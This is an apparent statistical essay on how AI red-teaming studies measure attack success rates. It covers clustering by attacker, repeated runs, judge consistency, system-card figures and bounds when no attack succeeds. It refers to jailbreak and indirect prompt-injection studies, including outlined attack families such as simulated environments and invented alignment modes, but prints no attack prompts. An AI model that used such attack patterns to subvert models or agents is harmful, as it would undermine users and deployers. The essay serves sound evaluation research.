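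Li and colleagues put exact binomial intervals around their ASRs, and these intervals assume that the 240 behaviours are independent. But the behaviours shared attackers. At least six red teamers worked on each defence, the line-up changed, and the paper acknowledges that the red teamers' skill may have varied. If exactly six people attacked each defence, each handled 40 behaviours, and the ICC was 0.1, the design effect would be 4.9, which would raise the standard error of RR's ASR from 3.2 to 7.1 percentage points.

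This matters for the paper's comparison of two defences, Cygnet and RR. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than RR, but the human attackers broke 70% of behaviours on Cygnet and only 52% on RR. If a separate group of six people had attacked each defence, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to 40 points, and Cygnet might have faced better attackers. If the same people attacked both, most of the difference in skill would cancel out. The paper's main finding doesn't depend on who attacked which defence. On a third defence, LAT, humans broke 75% of behaviours, while six automated attacks together broke 10%.

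In a separate experiment, the attackers tried to recover hazardous biological knowledge that a model had been trained to forget. They chose from 43 questions, avoiding any that someone else had taken, and had no time limit per question. They succeeded on 22. Because each question had only one attacker, the results don't show whether a failure reflects a hard question or a weak attacker.

### Twenty people and 82 attempts

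A small study can lose much less information to clustering. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that faces prejudice in South Korea. Each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about their own group. Together they made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous.

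| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous attempts count as failures | 63% |
| Ambiguous attempts left out | 76% |
| Ambiguous attempts count as successes | 80% |
| People who succeeded at least once | at most 95% |

At least one of the 20 participants failed at every attempt. The group made 82 attempts, an average of 4.1 each. With an ICC of 0.2 and equal numbers of attempts, the design effect is 1.6, so the 82 attempts are worth about 51 independent ones. This widens the 95% margin of error for the 63% rate from about 10 points to 14. How ambiguous attempts are counted matters more, since it moves the rate by 17 points.

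The small number of people is a bigger problem when the results are broken down by strategy. Kim and colleagues report a 100% success rate for two strategies. The first was to set up a context in which the request seems acceptable, and five people used it in a total of six attempts. Even if all six were independent, the exact 95% interval would extend down to 54%. The second was to push a conversation to become more aggressive, and seven people used it in a total of nine attempts. People may have used it mainly when a conversation was already going well for them, which would make it look more effective than it is.

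The attempts were also related over time. Most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. They then kept the prompt that had worked and changed the role or the setting. One person used role play with different characters in five of eight attempts. Later successes partly repeat the same discovery, so the first is more informative about a person's ability.

Participants also chose their own targets. Sixteen of the 20 attacked ChatGPT, while Copilot and Perplexity had one attacker each, so the study can't separate the effect of either of those products from the effect of its attacker. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. They may have written better attacks or been more likely to judge a response harmful.

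### Public competitions

The large competitions have many more people and attempts. The table compares them with the two studies in which attackers rated their own success.

| Dataset | People | Average attempts per person | Success rate over attempts | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 63% | Conversation |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 120 | 35% | Conversation |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 585 | 3.2% | Chat |
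| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 900 | 3.4% | Attack, as counted by the organisers |

The success rates are not comparable because the targets, goals and judges all differ. The number of attempts per person matters more for clustering. With 585 attempts per person, even an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 7.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall figure of 12.7%, which is higher than this 3.4% at least partly because its main metric divides successes by user sessions.

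In the prompt injection competition, agents that use software tools had an ASR of 4.82%, with a reported 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval from 90,000 independent chats would be about that wide. If the 464 entrants had each made an equal share of those chats, and their success rates had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the ICC would be about 0.05 and the interval would be about 4.3% to 5.3%. The true interval is probably even wider, because a few entrants contributed far more than the rest.

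Coding agents had an ASR of 2.51%, so tool-using agents would still look more vulnerable on these scenarios. But the competition had only 18 tool-use scenarios and 15 coding scenarios. If ASRs vary across scenarios with a standard deviation of four points, the gap between the two kinds of agent in a wider population of scenarios could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 5 points.

### One discovery, many successes

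Some of the best evidence on concentration comes from near-copies of the same attack. The organisers of the prompt injection competition searched the successful attacks for groups with almost identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios. They found five such groups, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes only in outline.

| Group of attacks | Successful attacks | Scenarios | Models | People |
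|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| Visually formatted rules | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Official-looking protocol | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Invented alignment modes | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless opening | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group. They are strong evidence that one idea works against many models and in about half of the scenarios, but they count as only one observation of how often attackers find such an idea. Nine people submitted the 19 attacks in the last group, so these are better evidence that attackers can find an idea independently, although the paper notes that entrants may have known the same techniques beforehand.

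Removing duplicates doesn't solve this. The organisers deleted attacks that were identical for the same model and behaviour, but an attack that differed by a single character counted as new. When they compared strategies, they acknowledged that one person might have sent many attempts of the same kind, but they left these in because they didn't know how best to remove them. An analyst can instead cluster by attacker, which keeps every attempt but stops one person's variants from counting as separate discoveries.

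The three most successful strategies had attack success rates of 4.3%, 4.1% and 4.0%. Even if every attempt is independent, the 0.2-point gap between the first two has a standard error of about 0.24 points, so the data don't show which strategy is best.

### Skilled attackers and weak models

A model's ASR depends on who attacks it and when. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers added OpenAI's o3 late in the competition and warns that this may have inflated its ASR. By then, entrants had been practising on other models for weeks. A random intercept for each attacker wouldn't correct for this, because it treats a person's skill as constant. The analyst would also need a term for experience, such as the number of attempts the person had already made.

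In the prompt injection competition, the organisers found no clear relationship between a model's ASR and the number of people who attacked it. They take this as a sign that the differences in ASR come from the models. But two models attacked by the same number of people may still have faced attackers who differed in skill or effort.

Their transfer experiment is a better test because they ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model that could process them, so the attackers' choice of target no longer affected which attacks each model faced. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition by a wide margin, but its transfer rate of 45% was lower than those of Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Part of Gemini's poor result in the competition may therefore reflect how entrants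 attacked it. The transfer experiment is also biased, because every attack had already succeeded at least once and each model's set included the attacks that had originally broken it.

In the same experiment, attacks that had broken robust models also worked well on weaker ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

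Attacker skill could explain some of this pattern. The people who broke Opus were probably among the best entrants, and their attacks might have transferred well whichever model they were first aimed at. An analyst could test this by comparing attacks that first broke Opus with attacks by the same person that first broke a weaker model. If the Opus attacks still transferred better, skill alone couldn't explain the difference. This comparison requires the entrants' identities, and the organisers gave the full dataset only to the British and American government AI institutes.

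## What do automated attack studies show about behaviours, strategies and random seeds?

Researchers can rerun an attack program from scratch on the same behaviour with a new random seed, the number that determines its random choices. This lets them measure how closely two separate runs on one behaviour agree, which they can't do with most datasets of human attacks.

### Two runs on the same behaviour

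Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, made three such runs on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public list. They mainly wanted to know whether different safeguards fail on the same requests, but their runs against the target with no safeguard give the cleanest measurement. The target was Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. The attack searched for a combination of stock sentences to frame the request, refining it over 30 rounds. A typical run tried 720 candidates, but the researchers scored only the final prompt, so each run counts as one attempt.

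The attack succeeded on 74% of the 300 attempts. The correlation between the outcomes of two runs averaged 0.62 (0.66, 0.64 and 0.56 for the three pairs of runs). This is an ICC for actual successes and failures, so it can be used directly to calculate the design effect, which is 1 + 2 × 0.62 = 2.24. The 300 attempts therefore give about as much information as 134 independent ones.

| Runs per behaviour | Attempts | Effective sample size |
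|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 123 |
| 3 | 300 | 134 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 152 |
| No limit | No limit | 161 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a 95% interval of 69% to 79% for the ASR, calculated as if the 300 attempts were independent. With a correlation of 0.62, the interval should be wider, about 67% to 81%, for a claim about behaviours like these in general, and narrower, about 71% to 77%, for a claim about only these 100 behaviours.

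The same problem affects their significance tests. One safeguard, which answers several scrambled copies of each prompt and takes a vote, lowered the ASR from 74% to 65%. They paired the attempts by behaviour and run, and found 43 that succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, which gives p = 0.0003. They pooled the three runs because picking the smallest of three separate p-values would produce too many false positives, but pooling counts each behaviour three times. In the worst case, where every behaviour gave the same result in all three runs, only about 14 and 5 pairs would be independent, giving p of about 0.06. Averaging the three runs for each behaviour and then comparing the 100 averages avoids both problems.

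### How much does the behaviour explain?

Alotaibi and Ahmed also fitted a multilevel model to all 2,400 outcomes from the unprotected target and seven safeguards. It has a coefficient for each of these eight conditions and a random intercept for each behaviour. The intercepts have a standard deviation of 2.73 on the logit scale. If the average behaviour breaks half the time, one that is a standard deviation easier breaks 94% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation harder breaks 6% of the time. The formula for the logit-scale ICC gives

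2.73² ÷ (2.73² + 3.29) = 7.45 ÷ 10.74 = 0.69,

which agrees with the published 0.693.

This is 69% of the variance in the model's hidden score, although they describe it as 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds. For actual outcomes, excluding a guard model that blocked almost everything, the fitted model implies a correlation of only 0.49 between two safeguards attacked on the same behaviour. The observed average for those pairs was 0.59. An analyst who has repeated runs should therefore calculate the correlation directly from them.

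The estimate of 2.73 may also be too high because the searches against each safeguard started from prompts that the search without safeguards had found for the same behaviour. Outcomes for the same behaviour therefore share a starting point as well as a level of difficulty, and in a model with only a behaviour intercept, the estimated effect of difficulty includes the effect of the shared starting point.

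Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the measurement on a second target, Llama 2 7B, and with a second attack, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after reading each reply.

| Target and attack | ASR without safeguards | ICC on the logit scale | Correlation between two runs | Effective sample size of 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, sentence search | 74% | 0.69 | 0.62 | 134 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentence search | 15% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 187 |
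| Vicuna 7B, rewriting model | 22% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 188 |

The ICC depends on the target and the attack, and 100 behaviours give only a rough estimate of it. On Llama 2, the three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, so a team that stopped after two runs would have reported 0.50. Both targets date from 2023, and attacks on current models succeed much less often. Someone planning a test today could use 0.3 to 0.6 as a starting guess, but it would be better to measure the ICC as soon as a few behaviours have repeated runs.

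### Does a hard behaviour stay hard under another attack?

The multilevel model in the earlier section assumes that each behaviour has one difficulty that applies to every strategy. Results from the two attacks on Vicuna partly test this assumption. The sentence search succeeded on 222 of 300 attempts. The rewriting model, which had about a thirtieth as many tries per attempt, succeeded on 67 of 300. When the attempts are paired by behaviour and run, both attacks succeeded in 61 pairs, only the search in 161, only the rewriting model in 6, and neither in 72.

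These counts give a correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.62 between two runs of the search, but the two attacks' success rates differ so much that their correlation can't exceed 0.32. The search also succeeded in 61 of the 67 cases where the rewriting model did, compared with about 50 expected if the two attacks were unrelated. Difficulty therefore carries over to some extent from one attack to the other, but an analyst who assumes that it carries over completely will underestimate how much information the second attack adds about a behaviour.

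### Five templates behind 20,812 attacks

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* examines whether the wording of a red team's instructions changes its success rate. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real human exercises. A language model rewrote each set for three risk domains (autonomy, physical and psychological harm) at three levels of detail. The same model then wrote 100 starting prompts from each of the 45 versions, and an automated attack refined them against five open target models. After the researchers dropped failed responses, 20,812 attack-response pairs remained, and about 17% of them were successes.

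They calculated bootstrap intervals for the ASR under each kind of instruction, and also fitted a mixed model with random intercepts for the risk domain, the source template and the target. The table compares the two analyses for properties of the template. The last two columns give the size of the effect in standard errors, the first from the bootstrap intervals and the second from the mixed model's likelihood ratio test.

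| Property of the instructions | ASR with it | ASR without it | Bootstrap | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of harmful topics | 21.7% | 14.4% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Definitions of the harm | 15.1% | 18.7% | 6.6 | 2.0 |

The bootstrap intervals are as narrow as those from the usual formula for independent attempts, so they don't account for anything the attempts share. The mixed model accounts for differences between templates, which removes most of the apparent certainty.

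Even the mixed model's p-values are probably too small. Only two of the five templates contain examples, and only two define the harm (one template does both), so each effect is estimated by comparing two templates with three others, however many attacks are run. Estimating an average and the two effects from five templates leaves two degrees of freedom. Using a t distribution with two degrees of freedom raises the p-values from below 0.001 to about 0.08 for examples and from 0.04 to about 0.18 for definitions. The paper also reports z-tests of the same effects, and applying the same t distribution to those results gives p-values of about 0.02 for examples and 0.12 for definitions.

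The problem is clearer in a replication with a stronger attacking model. When the statistical model included the template intercept, neither effect was significant (p = 0.083 for examples and 0.182 for definitions). The researchers then removed the intercept because it overlaps with the two properties, and both effects became significant at p < 0.001. They present this as confirming the original findings.

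The overlap is real, but it reflects the limited evidence that five templates provide. Without the intercept, the model treats thousands of attacks from the same template as separate evidence about examples and definitions, which is the pseudoreplication that Hurlbert described. In the replication, the templates' intercepts had a variance of 0.207. The difference between the average of two templates and the average of three therefore has a standard error of at least √(0.207 ÷ 2 + 0.207 ÷ 3), or 0.42 on the logit scale. Five templates could reliably show an effect of examples only if examples more than doubled the odds of success.

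The comparison between levels of detail is better designed because the researchers varied the level within every template. The effect is clear in the mixed model, with the ASR falling from 18.3% for instructions that name a broad domain to 16.1% for those that name a narrower area within it. But each domain has only one narrower area, and the fall was 0.3 percentage points for autonomy harm, 1.5 for physical harm and 4.7 for psychological harm. The model has no random slope for domain, which means assuming that the effect is the same in all three. If we treat the domains as a sample, a test on the three differences gives a p-value of about 0.24.

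The model also has no intercept for the starting prompt, although each prompt went to all five targets. If two attacks from the same starting prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 20,812 pairs provide about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, without accounting for templates.

Five targets are also too few to estimate how much targets differ. When the researchers added a well-defended frontier model as a sixth, the estimated variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. Their conclusion that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target holds only for the original five.

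### The best variant and all the variants

A single attack method can also have many settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes that researchers publish the ASR of every setting they tested, together with two summaries:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

union coverage = share of requests broken by at least one setting.

A variant sensitivity of 0 means every setting does equally well, and a value near 1 means the best setting is far above the average. The paper illustrates both measures with 100 requests from HarmBench and two attacks. The first, PAIR, uses a language model to refine a prompt, and the paper runs it with three templates and one to three rounds of refinement. The second, bijection learning, teaches the target a substitution code and then sends the request in that code, and the paper runs it with 36 settings.

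| Attack and target | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

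Union coverage is the same measure as the Top-1 rate over transformations, so it cannot fall as researchers add settings. The paper takes the gap between the best setting's ASR and the union coverage as evidence that different settings break different requests, but some of that gap comes from making more attempts. For example, two runs of Alotaibi and Ahmed's search that differ only in seed, each with an ASR of 74% and with outcomes correlated at 0.62, would together break about 81% of behaviours.

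The two explanations are hard to separate in the PAIR results. With one round of refinement on Mistral, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If their successes had been independent, that last figure would have been 49%. Perhaps each template suits different requests, or perhaps success after a single round is mostly luck and three runs of one template would also have reached about 48%. Telling these apart would have required running the same template several times.

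Variant sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral, the bijection attack did best when the code left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not encoded at all. The six such settings had ASRs from 49% to 81%, with a mean of 66%, so their variant sensitivity is only 0.19. Almost all of the other 30 settings did badly, and they pulled the overall mean down to 15.9%. Adding more poor settings would raise the variant sensitivity without changing the attack's best setting. The mean would predict real attackers' success rate only if they picked their settings at random from this grid.

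The proposal is still useful because most papers publish less. Publishing the full grid of outcomes, with one entry for each request and setting, would be even more useful. Readers could then calculate both measures for any settings and cluster the results by request. Each bijection experiment scored 3,600 responses, but these came from only 100 requests, so the 43% coverage on Llama has a standard error of about five points as an estimate for similar requests.

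### When ten verdicts must agree

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak as a success only if the judge calls it harmful in all k evaluations. They tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies responses as safe or harmful. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they report. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

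The paper concludes that a single verdict overstates success. But the fall in measured success disappeared completely when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so that it always gave a response the same verdict. If each evaluation had used a newly generated response, some of those responses would have failed even with a consistent judge. The ten verdicts must therefore have concerned the same response, and the fall measures the judge's inconsistency.

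If q is the chance that the judge calls a particular response harmful, then

ASR with k agreeing verdicts = average of q^k over responses.

Requiring all verdicts to agree lowers the ASR as verdicts are added, whereas success over K tries rises with every extra try. Suppose every response really is harmful and the judge independently recognises each one 98% of the time. The ASR is then 98% with one verdict but 82% with ten. Requiring ten verdicts to agree removes false alarms, but it also discards real successes that the judge misses even once. A majority vote is less biased towards rejecting successes.

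An automated search often stops at the first response that its judge calls harmful, so it tends to select responses that the judge happened to misread, which inflates the measured success rate. A single new verdict on the chosen response corrects for this on average.

Testing whether a jailbreak prompt works reliably is a separate task that requires new responses to the same prompt. If a prompt works half the time, the chance that it works on ten new responses in a row is about one in a thousand.

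### Why a verdict is not an attack

When a judge reads the same response ten times, the target model has still answered only once. Alotaibi and Ahmed's data show how little the extra verdicts can add. They split repeated judgments of identical responses into two sets, took the majority verdict in each, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Two separate runs on the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.62. Roughly 62% of the variance in outcomes therefore lies between behaviours, 31% between runs on one behaviour and 7% between verdicts on one response. For n behaviours, m runs on each and v verdicts on each response,

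variance of the ASR = σ² × [0.62 ÷ n + 0.31 ÷ nm + 0.07 ÷ nmv],

where σ² is the variance of a single outcome, ASR × (1 − ASR). With 100 behaviours, three runs and one verdict, the standard error is 3.8 points. Ten verdicts on every response would lower it to 3.7. An analyst who counted those 3,000 verdicts as independent attacks would report 0.8.

Repeated verdicts also can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, one of the two researchers labelled 80 responses on which all five verdicts had agreed, and disagreed with the judge on 17.

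### What a random seed is

Random seeds don't form clusters in the way that attackers do, because seeds don't differ in skill. Good results with seed 3 on one behaviour are no reason to expect good results with it on the next. Each new seed starts another campaign against the same behaviour.

The one exception is when two experimental conditions use the same seed and the difference between them doesn't affect the search. The program then repeats exactly the same attack in both. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this fault in an earlier version of their own work, where it made different safeguards appear to fail together. They then gave every search its own seed and checked that no more than 2% of the final prompts matched.

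Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical results either. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 700 prompts through the same pipeline again, 6.3% of the responses differed, because the order in which a computer batches its calculations can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

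Monteuuis and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds. For most combinations, the highest and lowest ASRs differed by at most 20 points, but for one attack the difference reached 50. The researchers attribute part of this to their test set of only ten prompts, where a single changed outcome moves the ASR by ten points. Given an ASR of 74% and a correlation of 0.62 between runs, a set that small would by itself produce an average spread of about 20 points across five seeds. On 100 prompts, the expected spread is about six points.

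The appendix gives 95% intervals based on 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 independent runs. This doesn't fit the ten-prompt set, and JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful requests. Most of the percentages in the paper are even numbers, as they would be with 50 runs. The interval around PAIR's 80% would be much wider with 50 runs than with 5,000.

| Assumption | 95% interval |
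|---|---|
| 5,000 independent runs | 79% to 81% |
| 50 independent runs | 67% to 89% |
| 50 runs on ten prompts, with a correlation of 0.62 | about 54% to 93% |

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend averaging over at least three seeds. This gives a steadier ASR for the prompts on the list, but it doesn't increase the sample beyond ten prompts. The finding that the judge's temperature matters is more secure, because it comes from comparing verdicts on the same attacks and appeared in every combination.

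### Is an attacking model a unit like a human attacker?

Many automated attacks use a language model to write the prompts, and some models are better at this than others, just as some people are. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared 22 attacking models on up to 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 pairs. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse the task, then tested each pair on the same 50 HarmBench behaviours. They counted a behaviour as broken if any of up to 25 tries succeeded, and kept each pair's highest ASR among four attack methods.

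The attacking models' average success rates rose with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84. As with a human attacker, a model's skill affects its results against many targets, so its attempts form a cluster. The design is better than a human competition's because nearly every model attacks the same targets and tries to elicit the same behaviours, so an analyst can separate skill from difficulty without having to account for who chose to attack what.

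Panfilov and colleagues restarted the attacking model for each behaviour. They point out that human attackers carry a successful trick from one behaviour to the next, as the participants in the study by Kim and colleagues did. A restarted model has the same skill on every behaviour but can't use what it discovered on earlier ones. This makes its campaigns easier to analyse but less like a human attack. If an attack program saves successful strategies between behaviours, an analyst should treat its attempts as a sequence, as with a person's.

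The 22 models also amount to fewer than 22 independent attackers. They come from five families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5), and all of them used the same four attack methods with prompts written by people. Models in one family share much of their training, so the effective number of attackers is between 5 and 22. If it were eight, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.84 would run from about 0.3 to 0.97. That would still support the finding that more capable models attack better, but the strength of the relationship would be very uncertain. Every pair also shares the same 50 behaviours, which further limits the evidence.

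In most of these attacks, an inner judge scores each response and guides the next prompt. Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and varied this judge. The success rate over 25 tries hardly changed, but the prompt that the judge ranked highest succeeded more often when the judge was more capable. If a study reports only the top-ranked prompt, the unit it measures is therefore the combination of attacking model, attack method and inner judge.

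Panfilov and colleagues forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models by treating a person as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. This assumes that people and models with equal scores attack equally well. The results of Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since their human attackers far outperformed six automated attacks on one defence. People and models should therefore not share one distribution of random intercepts for attackers. Attacking models could have their own distribution, with capability score as a predictor and model family as a further level.

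A study that uses one attacking model has a sample of one attacker, however many prompts that model writes. The main experiment on red-teaming instructions had only one. When the researchers switched to a stronger attacker, they also changed the model that rewrote the instructions and the set of targets, and the variance between templates rose from 0.021 to 0.207. The 20,812 pairs from the first attacker did not indicate that the variance could be this much higher.

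## What do safety reports count, and what does a test with no successes show?

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests and their results. Two results in the same card can have different units. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of how well the model resists attack.

| Test of Astra | Unit | Attempts per unit | Does the attack adapt? | Interval |
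|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | Prompt | Apparently one | No | 95%, with no mention of clustering |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks | Set of n attacks, any of which can break the model | n | Yes | None mentioned |
| Indirect prompt injection, in-house test | Query to the model | One | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Indirect prompt injection, outside test | Behaviour | 1, 10 or 15 | No, the attacks come from a fixed collection | None mentioned |

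In the in-house injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of queries, so the attack success rate was 0.21%. In the outside test, by the security company Gray Swan, the rate was 8.5%. The second figure is higher partly because a behaviour in that test counts as broken if any of 15 attempts succeeds. The attacks also differed, so a reader can't convert one figure into the other.

The prompts in the first test came from attacking models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak its earlier models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is a good check that Astra hasn't just learned to resist familiar attacks. But if the interval treats prompts by the same attacker as independent, it is too narrow for a claim about other attackers.

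The choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were bound to do worse in this test, because the attackers had designed the prompts to break earlier models. The gap between Astra and its predecessors is therefore probably larger than it would be on attacks designed without any of them in mind. When testing an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples on which all its models had been consistently safe. This made differences between models easier to see, but it also made every model's failure rate higher than it would have been on the full set.

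Other reports vary in how clearly they state the unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* labels its figures for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Digital Applied (2026) cites a less clear figure from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is probably a share of attempts, because a share of scenarios could be that low only with more than 200 scenarios.

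### One attempt and 200 attempts side by side

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives success rates for both single and repeated attempts at the same attack. According to VentureBeat, without extra safeguards, a prompt injection against the model as it operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With them, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

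If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. It took 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. A reader can estimate this clustering from the two rates without seeing the log. Under the beta-binomial model, and assuming that the attacker didn't learn from earlier attempts, they imply an ICC of about 0.38 between attempts at the same scenario.

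That estimate depends heavily on the assumed beta distribution. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Fitting a beta distribution to the first two rates gives an ICC of about 0.04 and predicts 85% within 100 attempts, well above the actual rate. Fitting it to the first and third gives an ICC of about 0.11. Readers can check the assumption this way when a report publishes success rates for several numbers of attempts.

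### Four prompts out of 328

Kaur gives a historical example of an unclear unit from Anthropic's July 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the rate is 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur considers this informative.

According to Kaur, however, Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and reported only the number of prompts. Users receive one response at a time, so the share of harmful responses is closer to what they would experience. Readers can't calculate that share because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. It does report that the jailbreak disrupted the model in about half of the responses to one flagged prompt, so the five responses to a prompt sometimes differed.

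A reader who knew the rule for flagging a prompt could at least put limits on the missing rate. If one harmful response was enough, the four prompts produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses. If the rule used an average over the five responses, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced harmful responses, and the upper limit would not hold.

### The rule of three

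Suppose 300 attempts all fail. The observed success rate is 0%, and the usual standard error formula also gives zero, even though the attack could still work occasionally. A more useful calculation finds how high the true success rate could be before 300 failures in a row would become unlikely.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

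upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 300 attempts, the exact formula and the approximation both give 1.0%. This is a one-sided 95% bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7 ÷ n, or 1.2%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found an attack success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 worked in a web browser. If the scenarios are independent draws from a wider population, the upper bound on the share of scenarios with a successful attack is 2.3%. This bound applies only to the attacks Anthropic used and the number of attempts it made. In Gray Swan's broader test of the same model, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%.

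More attempts at each scenario would not lower the 2.3%, although they would make a result with no successes more impressive. *Prompt Injection Robustness* describes a test of Claude Mythos Preview that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and the rate stayed near zero with 100, but the test had only 19 scenarios. Even if every attack on those 19 had failed, up to 15% of similar scenarios might still be breakable within 100 attempts.

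### Ten attackers with 30 attempts each

Suppose the 300 failures came from ten attackers who made 30 attempts each, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the effective sample size is 300 ÷ 9.7, or about 31. Using 31 instead of 300 in the exact formula raises the upper bound from 1.0% to 9.2%.

This is only a rough guide, because the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an average, while a bound for zero successes depends on the probability of seeing none. Clustering may not change both by the same factor. Kaur also points out that the exact binomial interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size generally isn't a whole number.

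A beta-binomial bound uses the probability of no successes directly. An ICC of 0.3 means that α + β = 1 ÷ 0.3 − 1 = 2.33. For the chance that all ten attackers fail every time to be 5%, each must have a 74% chance of failing 30 times in a row. By the earlier formula for K failed tries, this happens when α is 0.104, which gives an upper bound on the average success rate of 0.104 ÷ 2.33, or 4.5%. About 65 independent failures would give the same bound. That is more than the 31 that the design effect suggests, but far fewer than the 300 attempts made.

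| ICC | Upper bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 16.8% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

The beta-binomial bound still depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of success rates across attackers. If some attackers instead share one success rate and the others never succeed, an ICC of 0.3 gives an upper bound of 9.5%. At that bound, about a quarter of attackers succeed on 37% of their attempts, and ten attackers drawn at random would include none of them about 5% of the time.

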